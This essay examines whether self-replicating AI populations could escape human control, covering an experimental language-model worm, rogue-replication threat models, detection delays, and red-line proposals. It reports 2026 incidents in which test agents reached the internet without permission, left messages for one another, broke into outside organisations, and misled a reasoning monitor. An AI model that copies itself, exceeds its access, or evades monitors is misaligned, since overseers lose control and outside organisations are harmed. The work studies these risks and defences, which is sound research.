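Whether a spreading population can be stopped depends less on the number of copies than on whether one remedy works against all of them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Yet everyone could protect their machines with the same software patch.

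**Resistance to removal.** Removing only some of the programs favours those that evade removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, since a bacterium that resists one will probably die from another.

Using two removal methods at once can leave far fewer survivors than using them one after the other, if the population has time to regrow in between. Suppose there are a million rogue programs, each method misses one program in 1,000, and evading one method doesn't help a program evade the other. If people use both methods at once, they can expect one program to survive. If they use only one, about 1,000 programs survive, all able to evade it. If these grow back to a million before people try the second method, about 1,000 programs will survive that too, and they will be able to evade both methods.

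The comparison with antibiotics is too pessimistic about how quickly defenders can respond. Developing a new drug takes years, but a defender who captures a rogue program can take it apart and might have a remedy within days. The comparison may also understate how well the programs can adapt. Bacteria become resistant to a drug only if resistant individuals already exist or arise by mutation, while a program that can plan might notice that a removal method works and find a way around it within its own lifetime.

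**Human dependence.** People might know how to remove the programs but depend too heavily on the computers running them to shut those computers down. If rogue agents occupied 1% of the servers in a large data centre and the operator couldn't tell them apart from customers' programs, the only certain remedy would be to switch off every server. The operator might refuse to do that if some of the servers held a hospital's records.

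People can reduce this obstacle by preparing for it. A hospital that keeps paper forms and a few clean, disconnected computers can keep working through a shutdown that would paralyse one without them. The point of no return would therefore come earlier in a society that had given up such backups, even if the rogue agents were the same.

A spreading population is harder to stop if people cannot cut off its supplies. Programs need electricity and chips, and robots also need motors and batteries. As long as people make these things, they can in principle slow the population by withholding them, even without finding the copies. No robot is close to being able to make everything it needs.

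In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a "rogue replication" threat model describing how AI agents outside human control might earn money, possibly through fraud, and use it to buy or rent processors from people. The agents would spread the processors over many hidden sites, so that a raid on one would leave the rest running. METR found no barrier that would clearly prevent a population of such agents from becoming large.

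In this scenario the agents don't need to steal computers because they can buy them, but humans still control the chip factories. If sellers began to check their buyers carefully, the agents would have only the processors they already owned. If 10% of these failed each year, about 35% would be left after ten years, and they would be far slower than new ones. To avoid this decline, the agents would have to evade the checks indefinitely or take over the factories.

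A population of agents that is hard to shut down may still be unable to take over. It might fund itself through petty fraud for years without threatening any government, as human criminals do.

### What computer worms show

Boudry argues against fears of unstoppable software by comparing rogue AI to computer viruses and worms. These have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, but they have not taken over the internet or come close to causing civilisation to collapse. He expects the same "permanent arms race" with rogue AI. A reader of his blog adds that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, so a rogue AI would constantly have to steal computing power and could hardly hide stealing enough to train a better model.

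This is strong evidence because it comes from the real world, where administrators have stopped even fast-spreading worms. The harm was considerable but temporary, and people recovered control. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that NotPetya, another 2017 worm, caused more than $10 billion in damage.

Four decades of worms provide little evidence about how a population would spread if its methods changed. Some worms do rewrite their own code with every copy, which fits Boudry's description of worms as constantly mutating, but these changes mostly disguise the program and leave its way of breaking in the same. According to Guan and colleagues, every worm so far has exploited a fixed set of weaknesses that its designer chose in advance, so fixing those weaknesses has been enough to interrupt its spread.

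To test whether an AI worm could adapt, the same researchers built one that uses a language model to decide how to attack each computer. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses. In 15 week-long runs, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average and reached up to seven generations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts its overall success rate at about 37%. Because the worm could read published warnings, it also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its language model was trained.

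Repairing one weakness would not necessarily stop such a worm, since it could look for another. Slow repairs could also help it spread, as they did for WannaCry and NotPetya, which exploited a weakness that had had a patch available for months. The worm in the experiment worked out a new approach to each machine, but the experiment did not show evolution, in which descendants would inherit improvements and leave more copies because of them.

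The test also can't show how the worm would fare outside the test environment. The researchers deliberately left out features that would help it hide, so a well-monitored company might have caught it quickly, but a criminal would include those features. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, said of the similar Palisade tests that many such environments are "like soft jelly". He thought even a medium level of monitoring could make the results look much less alarming.

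### Computing power and better defences

An AI worm needs more powerful hardware than older worms did. WannaCry could run on almost any office computer of the right kind, but the model in the 33-machine test needed a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few machines have. When the worm took over a weaker machine, that machine had to send its queries to one with a suitable processor.

The worm's growth therefore depends on how many suitable processors it captures. Suppose one machine with such a processor, together with the weaker ones it directs, takes over ten more computers before someone removes it. If only one computer in 20 has a suitable processor, those ten will include an average of 0.5 machines that can replace it. The number of infected machines could rise for a while, but the worm would run out of suitable processors for its reasoning. Defenders could concentrate on the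 powerful machines and ignore most of the others.

A smaller model could run in more places but would be less capable. An AI consultant told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, could not feasibly self-replicate at present because it needs so much computing power. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, describes how an agent could avoid the size problem by copying only the small text files that shape its behaviour, instead of the model. These files are easy to move, but the agent then relies more on outside resources. If a company ran its model, that company could cut off all the copies it could identify.

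Defenders will also have AI. Clark suggests that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells, and Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. They warn that attackers have an economic advantage, because a worm that runs on stolen processors can infect another machine at no extra cost to the attacker. But defenders can use their own computers openly, and a single repair can protect millions of machines. Defensive agents that copied themselves would also need strict limits, or people would have a second population to control.

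Defences that improve over time also reduce the chance of evolutionary escape. *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants* models an infection that the immune system is certain to defeat unless a mutant arises that can outgrow the immune response. That response keeps strengthening, so a mutant that appears late is less likely to escape than one that appears early. In the worked example, the variant's *R* stayed at 1.5 for as long as its lineage lasted. If defenders could reduce it to below 1 before the variant became common, its lineage would probably die out too.

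A lasting stalemate is still possible. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the Anthropic researchers imagine a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, and advise people to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay". Such devices are plentiful. In 2025 one botnet, a network of machines hijacked by criminals, included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

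If nobody could ever remove such a population, people would have irreversibly lost control of those programs. People would still control almost everything else, as they do around the Great Lakes despite the zebra mussels. The programs might become less troublesome over time. Another reader of Boudry's blog points out that natural selection favors parasites for spreading rather than for doing harm, and a program that quietly used a little electricity would give people less reason to hunt it down than one that shut down hospitals.

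A mild population could still give rise to a worse one. New human diseases often come from animals that carry a virus without getting very sick, and a permanent population of nearly harmless programs could be a similar source. Each time one of the programs reached a new kind of network, it would be like another release in the worked example. At a 0.23% chance of escape per release, an escape becomes more likely than not after about 300 releases.

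## Could the threshold be crossed without anyone noticing?

People can act against a spreading population of AI systems only after they learn that it exists, and they could miss it in four ways. Different teams might each add one ability that is harmless on its own. Tests might examine single systems when the danger comes from their descendants. The population's early growth might be too small to notice, and people might recognise the threshold only after crossing it.

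### Abilities added one at a time

Suppose a software company sells an agent that writes code. One team gives it a memory that lasts from job to job. Another lets it start copies of itself to split up large jobs, and each copy begins with its parent's memory. Later, other teams let the agent revise its own instructions and give it a small budget for renting computers. Customers wanted all these features, and each team can truthfully report that its feature is safe. Together, the features let the agent change itself and rent computers to run copies that inherit the changes.

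Rana and Singh list five properties an assessor should look for in an AI deployment: making new copies, keeping changes that later copies inherit, producing variation, facing pressures that favour some variants, and having access to outside tools or computers. A company could review each property separately, but there are 26 ways to combine two or more of them. Rana and Singh argue that current rules concentrate on factors such as a model's abilities and intended use, which do not reveal when a single system has become a population.

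The people who give AI the abilities to modify and reproduce itself may never meet. The abstract of the *PNAS* paper on evolvable AI, reprinted in The Living Library, lists several lines of research that push AI towards open-ended evolution, including learning rules that improve themselves, agents that deploy themselves, and AI that writes code for robots. A hobbyist could combine published work from all of them without telling any of the researchers.

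Somebody still has to connect the pieces, and that person is well placed to notice what they can do together. A company could also watch reproduction most closely, since removing it makes the largest difference. But reproduction may be described as something routine, as in the example, where it was a way to finish large jobs sooner.

### Testing agents but not their descendants

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that every agent can pass its own safety check while the population it founds breaks a collective limit. The proofs depend on stated assumptions, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. Simple numerical examples illustrate how four of these failures work.

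In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 authorised copies of an agent, and the number doubles every generation. In each generation, one authorised copy in 100 also makes an unauthorised one. Monitoring removes unauthorised copies so quickly that each makes only half a new copy on average, and an evaluator who followed one would see its line die out. Yet after ten generations there would be about a million authorised copies and 6,800 unauthorised ones, because the number of unauthorised copies made by authorised ones also doubles every generation.

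Two lineages that would each die out alone can also grow when both are present. Suppose one is good at finding computers and the other is good at getting into them. An agent of either kind leaves 0.8 copies on average when only its own lineage is present, but 1.2 when both are. Evaluators who tested the lineages separately would find that both die out.

Changing the rules can have a similar effect. Imagine agents that last one generation. Under one rule, each agent on an office computer places two copies on home computers, and agents on home computers cannot copy themselves. Under a second rule, each agent on a home computer places two copies on office computers, and agents on office computers cannot copy themselves. If the company kept either rule in force, the population would soon die out. If it started with agents on office computers under the first rule and then switched rules every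 generation, the population would double each time.

Selection can push a population past a limit even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose regulators allow an average of one unauthorised copy per 100 agents. Ordinary agents make one copy per 1,000 agents, but a rare variant, initially one agent in 1,000, makes five per 100. At first the population's average is far below the limit. If the variant has the same advantage as the quick machines in the earlier example, the average passes the limit after about 57 generations.

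Evaluators could catch all four failures by testing whole populations over many generations. That would cost much more than testing one agent, and the test population would have to face the same rules, rivals and opportunities as the real one.

Test results may also stop being a good guide once people lose control of which systems are copied, a stage that *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) calls "decoupling". While people make that choice, behaving well helps a system spread, but so does merely appearing to behave well during evaluation. After decoupling, neither would help as much. A system could therefore pass every test honestly and still have descendants that behave differently, because selection would no longer favour what the tests measured.

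### Early growth and the cost of delay

Suppose a program gets loose and the number of copies doubles every 3 days, starting from one. The population reaches 10,000 after 13.3 doublings, or about 40 days. If someone detects it then, and an effective response takes 14 more days, the population will have grown another 25-fold, to about 250,000.

If people detect a population of *D* copies that doubles every *d* days, and they take *r* days to respond, they will face *D* × 2^(*r*/*d*) copies. The table compares the same program with one that doubles every 30 days.

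| | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 100 copies | 20 days | 199 days |
| Time to reach 10,000 copies | 40 days | 399 days |
| Copies 14 days after detection at 10,000 | 254,000 | 13,800 |
| Copies 28 days after detection at 10,000 | 6.5 million | 19,100 |

For half of the time before detection, there are fewer than 100 copies, which would be very hard to find among the world's computers. The slow-growing population can stay hidden for more than a year, but a two-week delay after that makes little difference.

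Detecting either population at 100 copies would leave one-hundredth as many copies to remove. A quicker response helps mainly against the fast population. Cutting the response time from 14 days to 7 would reduce the number of fast copies to remove from 254,000 to about 50,000, but the number of slow copies only from 13,800 to 11,800.

These figures assume steady doubling, although a real population's reproduction number would change as it spread.

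### Recognising the threshold afterwards

People could recognise the first machine able to reproduce with heritable differences by giving it a bench test. It is harder to tell whether a population has a reproduction number above 1, because chance affects how many copies each system leaves.

If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, an observer would need to count the offspring of about 440 systems to distinguish a reproduction number of 1.1 from 1 with reasonable confidence. A population that began with ten systems would take about 18 generations to provide that many. That is less than three weeks for programs that copy themselves daily, and 18 months for robots that take a month to copy themselves. An observer could recognise a reproduction number of 2 after counting the offspring of about eight systems. Slowly growing populations are therefore the hardest to recognise, but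 they also leave the most time to respond.

As Cadotte notes, showing that a population is evolving would take evidence about which lineages leave descendants and why. Population growth alone would not show this. Somebody would have to track lineages of programs over several generations, and probably nobody would start before suspecting that those lineages mattered.

The point of no return may be impossible to observe directly. People would learn about it from failed attempts to remove the systems, and after each failure they could reasonably hope that a better method would work.

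People's expectations could also make them slow to notice. According to TechRadar, public discussion of AI danger focuses on artificial general intelligence. Someone waiting for a machine as clever as a person might dismiss a crude replicator as another computer virus.

Müller and colleagues argue that the secrecy of AI development and the possibility of self-accelerating feedback should make everyone less confident about timing. That is a fair reason to doubt alarming forecasts as well as reassuring ones. If a dangerous population of AI systems could exist without visible signs, a lack of signs would be weak evidence of safety, but it would not be evidence of danger.

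### Delays in 2026

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some figures for how long AI companies take to notice what their agents have done. The agents were trying to complete tests that people had set, and none of the incidents involved evolution.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August, agents in a cybersecurity test reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, though this activity had played no part in the break-in. On 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet, investigators concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the attack.

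There had been earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The monitoring had partly worked, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

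Understanding the scale of the attack took longer. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says the investigation found that about 700 agents, not one or two, had attacked Hugging Face directly.

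OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

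The review had also missed a set of records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, then Hugging Face | From 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
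| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | About six to eight months |

Anthropic missed the earliest of three incidents for months. When news from OpenAI gave it a reason to look, it found all three in two days using records it had kept. A rogue program on a hijacked computer might leave no such records.

The table can't give an average delay because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The tests also ran without some of the safeguards in the companies' products. Both companies say those safeguards would have caught much of this behaviour, so people might notice similar behaviour in a product sooner.

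A fast-growing population is also unlikely to go unnoticed for as long as these incidents did. In 12 weeks, a population that doubled every 3 days would grow from one copy to more than 250 million, and people would surely have noticed it by then. One that doubled every 30 days would have only about seven copies. Long delays in detection are therefore most plausible for slow-growing populations and for agents that do not multiply at all.

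The OpenAI case also provides a rough check on the 14-day response in the worked example. The company reported that it had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models by 23 July, three days after the discovery, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI controlled the computers involved, and a shutdown across thousands of other people's machines would probably take longer.

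### Why a large population is hard to hide

The main argument against an unnoticed crossing is that a population large enough to threaten people would need a great deal of computing power, electricity or material. The owners of hijacked processors might notice slower performance or higher bills. But even Boudry, who expects defenders to keep hunting rogue AI, concedes that some feral AIs might go unnoticed by stealing only a little processing time and hiding the evidence.

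How easily anyone would notice the copies depends on where they run. If each copy needed a data-centre processor that draws 700 watts, 10,000 copies would use 7 megawatts and 250,000 would use 175 megawatts. Either group would be conspicuous in a single building. If the copies were spread among thousands of owners, each owner might see only one unusually busy machine.

A population of AI copies would be harder to notice on cheap devices. At 15 television boxes per copy, as in Anthropic's experiment, 10,000 copies would need 150,000 boxes. If each box used 5 watts, together they would draw 0.75 megawatts, but a household with one box would see almost no change in its electricity bill.

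Network traffic might still reveal the population. Cybernews reports that Kimwolf, the botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices, briefly overtook Google in a ranking of the most popular websites. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet of that size could hold 120,000 copies. A population that communicated less than Kimwolf might attract less attention, but it would still have to send large files each time it copied a model. The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* would avoid this because they copy only a few text files.

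People might also see the extra activity and mistake it for ordinary business. A company that already runs a million agents would have little reason to question a few thousand more. In the earlier example of the growing company, the 6,800 unauthorised copies made up less than 1% of the total.

Slow replicators could be an early warning. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic expects autonomous AI systems to replicate slowly at first and to use insecure devices. If so, people might find a small, clumsy population and improve their defences before a faster one appeared. With a doubling time of 30 days, people would still have months to respond even if the population had reached 10,000.

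That would work only if a slow replicator came first and people recognised it and acted. The same researchers also consider a powerful model that quickly breaks into data centres, which would give much less warning. People are no more certain to act than to notice, as the on-call decision of 27 June shows. UK AISI considers early detection of replication abilities essential because the risks may be especially hard to reverse. Tests of these abilities can give a warning before anything has spread.

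### Programs compared with robots

The argument that people would notice is stronger for physical machines. If robots weighed 10 kilograms each and their number doubled every 30 days, one robot would become 10,000 in 13 months, with a total mass of 100 tonnes. At five controller chips per robot, they would have used 50,000 chips that they couldn't make themselves and that somebody would have sold or lost. A robot factory would be even harder to hide, except in remote places such as the deep sea.

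The builders of such a robot would have to deliberately end its dependence on people, so they would be unlikely to cross the capability threshold by accident. They might hide the crossing from regulators or competitors, but they would know about it. A software company, however, could combine the necessary abilities in a few ordinary updates.

Eiben and colleagues point out that people can record what robots sense, do and communicate in more detail than they can with animals, and that a central reproduction facility would let people keep count of the robots. They think robots are more likely to evade monitoring by withholding their data than by finding another way to reproduce. People could still find a robot that did this, because it is a physical object, but a program that stopped sharing data might leave no visible sign and only slightly warm the device it runs on, such as a television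 box.

Programs are easier to investigate in one respect, because computers can search old records very quickly. Anthropic could go back through 481 million of them, but nobody could search every warehouse that way. The gradual automation of whole industries could also go unnoticed, even if every factory were visible.

### Signs that people could watch for

No single sign would cover every kind of population.

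| Sign | What it could reveal | What it would fail to catch |
|---|---|---|
| More running copies than people have approved | Unauthorised copying on a company's own computers | Copies elsewhere, and copies that someone approved without looking |
| Ancestry records in which one variant leaves far more descendants | Selection among the recorded variants | Lineages missing from the records |
| Unexplained processor use or network traffic | Large or fast-growing populations | Slow populations, and agents that copy only small files |
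| Intrusions on decoy computers | A population spreading through insecure devices | Agents that rent computers or recognise decoys |
| Regrowth after a clean-up | Survivors, possibly resistant ones | Anything that happens before the first clean-up |
| Rising scores on replication tests | Growing ability, before anything spreads | Abilities that appear only when features or agents combine |
| Orders for motors, chips and batteries that match no known customers | Robots building robots | Robots that scavenge parts, and orders lost in a growing industry |

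Decoys could be particularly useful because they can detect small populations. Suppose there are 1.8 million insecure devices, 1,000 of them are decoys, and each new copy lands on a device at random. After about 1,250 copies, there is an even chance that at least one has landed on a decoy. That is three doublings earlier than detection at 10,000 copies, or 9 days earlier for the fast population and 90 days earlier for the slow one. The people running the decoys would still have to realise they had caught something new, and a program that targeted powerful machines might never reach a decoy television box.

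When a behaviour returns after a clean-up, the cause can be hard to identify. The behaviour may come from surviving copies, from evolution, or from the way people trained the next batch of agents, and each cause needs a different remedy. On 5 and 6 July, for example, OpenAI took measures that blocked the message board its agents had been using, and by 8 July agents had made another. Nothing had evolved in between, but some of these agents had gone through training while the first message board was in use.

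Any sign that depends on searching records will also produce false alarms. The four incidents at Anthropic involved seven test runs, but the first scan in its wider search selected 9.2 million of the 481 million records for closer reading. That was far more than people could read, so the company used Claude to review them. Claude found the known incidents again, but AI reviewers can make serious mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the most worrying of the company's first three incidents. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

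## Where could a line be drawn, and who would enforce it?

In 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles called for "strict safety and control measures" on any AI designed to self-replicate or to improve itself recursively. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Yann LeCun were among those who endorsed them, according to Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*. More recent proposals would forbid some kinds of copying. They usually set a red line, which *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defines as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a system crosses it.

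### What the proposals forbid

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, the computer scientist Russell (2023) told the US Senate that before releasing an AI system, developers should have to prove, among other things, that it will not copy itself or break into other computers. If a system did so, the authorities would terminate it, remove it from the market and perhaps fine its provider. In a 2024 paper quoted on Fudan University's page, Russell would forbid even failed attempts, because they indicate unacceptable intent.

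People could observe a breach of Russell's line, such as an agent sending its weights to an unapproved computer. Banning attempts helps because a failed attempt can alert people before any copy is running. The demand for proof is harder to meet, since Russell says the inner workings of language models are largely impossible to understand, and it is hard to see how a developer could prove much about what such a system will do. He sees the research that developers would have to do as one of the rule's benefits.

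In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and drew the line at what an AI system is able to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. The line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

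A laboratory test can reveal an ability before it does any damage. But some systems have already crossed the Beijing line if the line is read literally. The agents in the Fudan tests, for example, copied themselves without human help. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, accepts that self-replication is possible in principle but thinks current systems are not capable enough to do it at full scale on the internet. Anyone enforcing the line would have to decide whether it covers copying in a test or only full-scale replication on the internet.

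Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose the strictest line. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Any copy a system made without permission would be a breach, whatever its abilities or intentions. They are this strict because they think any gap in control favours the variants that can get through it. Eiben and colleagues propose a similar rule for robots, which could reproduce only in an approved centre.

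| Proposal | What it forbids | How someone would recognise a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's ban | A system copying itself, or trying to | Monitoring catches it in the act | An attempt that nobody sees |
| Beijing red line | The ability to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | A laboratory test | Some systems can already do it in easy conditions |
| Complete central control | Any AI reproduction that the controller has not permitted | A copy turns up with no permission on record | No such controller exists |
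| Robot reproduction centre | Robots reproducing anywhere else | A robot turns up that the centre did not build | It works only while robots need the centre |

The proposals also depend on what counts as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on risk testing, defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, including the model weights, application code and software environment, without human supervision. By that definition, Claude did not self-replicate in the Palisade tests, because the model it installed was Qwen. An agent that spread by copying a few text files would not meet the definition either. Claude may also not have crossed the Beijing line, if Qwen was less able than Claude.

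*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, avoids these gaps by counting any agent that another agent creates, even one with a different function. But this also covers every helper agent that a coding assistant starts. One of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 about automated AI research raised the same trade-off, arguing that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk people worry about.

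The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with others, suggests that a red line should forbid something measurable, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere. It gives self-replication as one example, without endorsing a law against it. Unauthorised copying might meet all three criteria, but copying in general fails the second, because online services start extra copies of themselves whenever they get busy, and nobody objects.

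### Can this system become a lineage?

Rana and Singh want regulators to look for a working evolutionary loop instead of a single forbidden act. They would add an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that companies already make. It would examine the whole system around a model, including its memory, tools and surroundings, for five properties:

- copying: the system can start new instances or copy itself without a person
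- lasting inheritance: prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies carry over to later copies
- variation: these can change, through rewriting, further training, merging models or making new tools
- selection pressure: something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales, users' attention, survival or success at evading controls
- access to the outside world: the system can reach browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution

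Selection pressure will rarely distinguish one product from another, because nearly all of them face selection through customer choices and test scores. Inheritance, meaning whether a system passes anything on to its successors, is a more informative criterion. An agent that starts a thousand copies and keeps nothing from any of them has no lineage, but a lineage may begin if it saves even one file of lessons for its successors.

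Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, covering everything from prompts and memories to reward models and deployment settings. If a customer-service agent started giving unwanted refunds, like the one described earlier, investigators could use good records to find the stored memory that caused the habit and every other agent that had inherited it, instead of the company having to test all its agents. The records could get complicated, since a model merged from three others has three parents.

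Under the proposed release conditions, an agent could not acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. It would run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, and an independent log would record its high-risk actions. Each variant would carry a signature that could later be revoked. Developers would also run shutdown tests, fixed in advance, to check whether the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar circumstances.

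An auditor could check most of these conditions, which makes them an improvement on the Beijing line. But Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds without giving any numbers. They don't say how many of the five properties should trigger controls or how strong each must be, and their letter reports no trial of the assessment. The signatures would also work only on computers that check them, so a hijacked television box would still run a revoked agent.

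### Three cases

The table applies the five properties to a coding assistant that starts sub-agents, a self-improving program like the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sealed test, and an imaginary factory, similar to AutoFac, that designs and builds robots.

| Property | Coding assistant | Self-improving program | Robot factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes, on computers the developer controls | Yes, though a search program runs each child | It builds robots, but not other factories |
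| Lasting inheritance | Only if it saves what sub-agents learn | Yes, in the code | Yes, in the design files |
| Variation | Only if it can change what it saves | Yes | Yes |
| Selection pressure | Yes, from customers and test scores | Yes, from test scores | Yes, from how robots perform and survive |
| Access to the outside world | Often | No | Yes |

Suppose a coding assistant divides a job among ten sub-agents, collects their work and deletes them. The system has copying, selection pressure and access, but no lineage, because the sub-agents pass nothing on to later ones. If the developer later lets the assistant save and revise notes for future jobs, that routine update adds both inheritance and variation. An assessment made only at release would miss this change, so the developer would have to repeat it whenever the assistant's memory or permissions changed.

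**The sealed test.** The self-improving program has four of the five properties, so by that count it looks more worrying than the simple version of the assistant. It has a complete evolutionary loop, but it is confined to a sealed test environment. Its safety depends on that seal, and OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that a test environment can leak. A person could also break the seal on purpose. The experiment is meant to find a better program, and somebody will eventually want to use the best one in a product. Moving it into a product deserves a fresh assessment, even if the program behaved perfectly during the test.

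The **robot factory** and its robots together have all five properties, the most of the three. Yet people could stop the robots from reproducing by switching off the factory or stopping its deliveries. The assessment covers whether a lineage could evolve, not how hard it would be to stop. Adding closure as a sixth property would distinguish this factory from one that could make its own chips and motors.

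### Safeguards for robot reproduction

A reproduction centre would give people several chances to intervene. Eiben and colleagues suggest that its operators could cap the number of robots built each day, test each new one before letting it out, and use a "kill switch" to halt all reproduction. Operators could also check each robot's digital design before building it and delete any design that failed a safety test, which would be much easier than catching a robot.

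Other safeguards would apply outside the centre. Every robot could carry a data recorder like an aircraft's. Designers could also make robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control, so that robots that found another way to reproduce would still not survive. This kind of dependence now limits every robot because nobody has solved the problem of closure, and designers would be preserving it deliberately.

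Eiben and colleagues also consider giving robots values that make them not want to reproduce independently. But evolution could change those values, so the centre would have to check that each new robot still had them. Simulations might warn of dangerous developments. The authors say it is not currently possible to predict accurately how robots will evolve, though predictions can be useful without being right in every detail, as weather forecasts are.

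The operators may be the weakest part of the system, because people become fond of robots. Evolution could favour big eyes or endearing sounds if these led people to give a robot extra energy or let it reproduce. An operator might then hesitate to use the kill switch. Some people might also object on moral grounds if they came to see the robots as a form of life. An automatic daily cap would depend less on operators' feelings.

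It may also be unclear who is responsible for a robot that emerged after many generations of random change. Eiben and colleagues adopt a "track-and-trace" standard, under which the robots must behave in line with human interests and at least one person must understand the process and its moral significance. They concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second requirement. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a blunter rule for software agents, which could also work for robots. A contract or policy would name a legally responsible person or company in advance and make them liable for anything an unregistered copy does. That person or company would then have a reason to prevent such copies, even if nobody could predict what the copies would do.

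### Company rules and public law

AI companies have already written rules for dangerous abilities. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in 2025. It cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as early steps towards red lines. Its example, which concerns hacking rather than self-copying, is OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyberattack ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The campaign calls for stronger and more consistent definitions of critical abilities across the companies.

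The companies have also tested for parts of self-replication. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini did not advance self-exfiltration (copying itself out of its developer's control), self-improvement or resource acquisition enough to indicate medium risk. According to Fudan University's comparison, the replication tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind involved installing Mistral-7B, a small model from another company. The result of such a test may therefore not show whether the tested model can copy itself.

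Each company writes its own framework, judges its own models against it and can revise it. If a company could relax a threshold just as its next model approached it, the threshold would only reflect current policy and would be a poor substitute for a red line. Outsiders would need the power to see the test results and object to changes.

Governments have so far mostly only recognised the risk. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 28 countries acknowledged that severe risks could come from AI able or inclined to evade human oversight, including by replicating without permission. The campaign's list of binding rules includes the EU AI Act, which bans some applications of AI, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but no law that specifically forbids AI to copy itself or machines to reproduce.

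The campaign proposes three levels of enforcement for a red line. A treaty would set common rules, so that companies could not avoid them by moving to a more permissive country. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check compliance. The campaign asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but for that date it proposes only a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers to open negotiations, with a binding treaty to follow.

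The Beijing scientists add a commercial incentive, under which countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that they met global standards. A company would find losing most of its customers harder to ignore than a scientific statement. The incentive would do little to restrain a criminal group or a hobbyist with nothing to sell. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines.

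The general danger has been easier to agree on than particular rules. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) drew on discussions among 76 experts. Loss of control was one of seven areas that came up, but not everyone supported the report's specific red lines.

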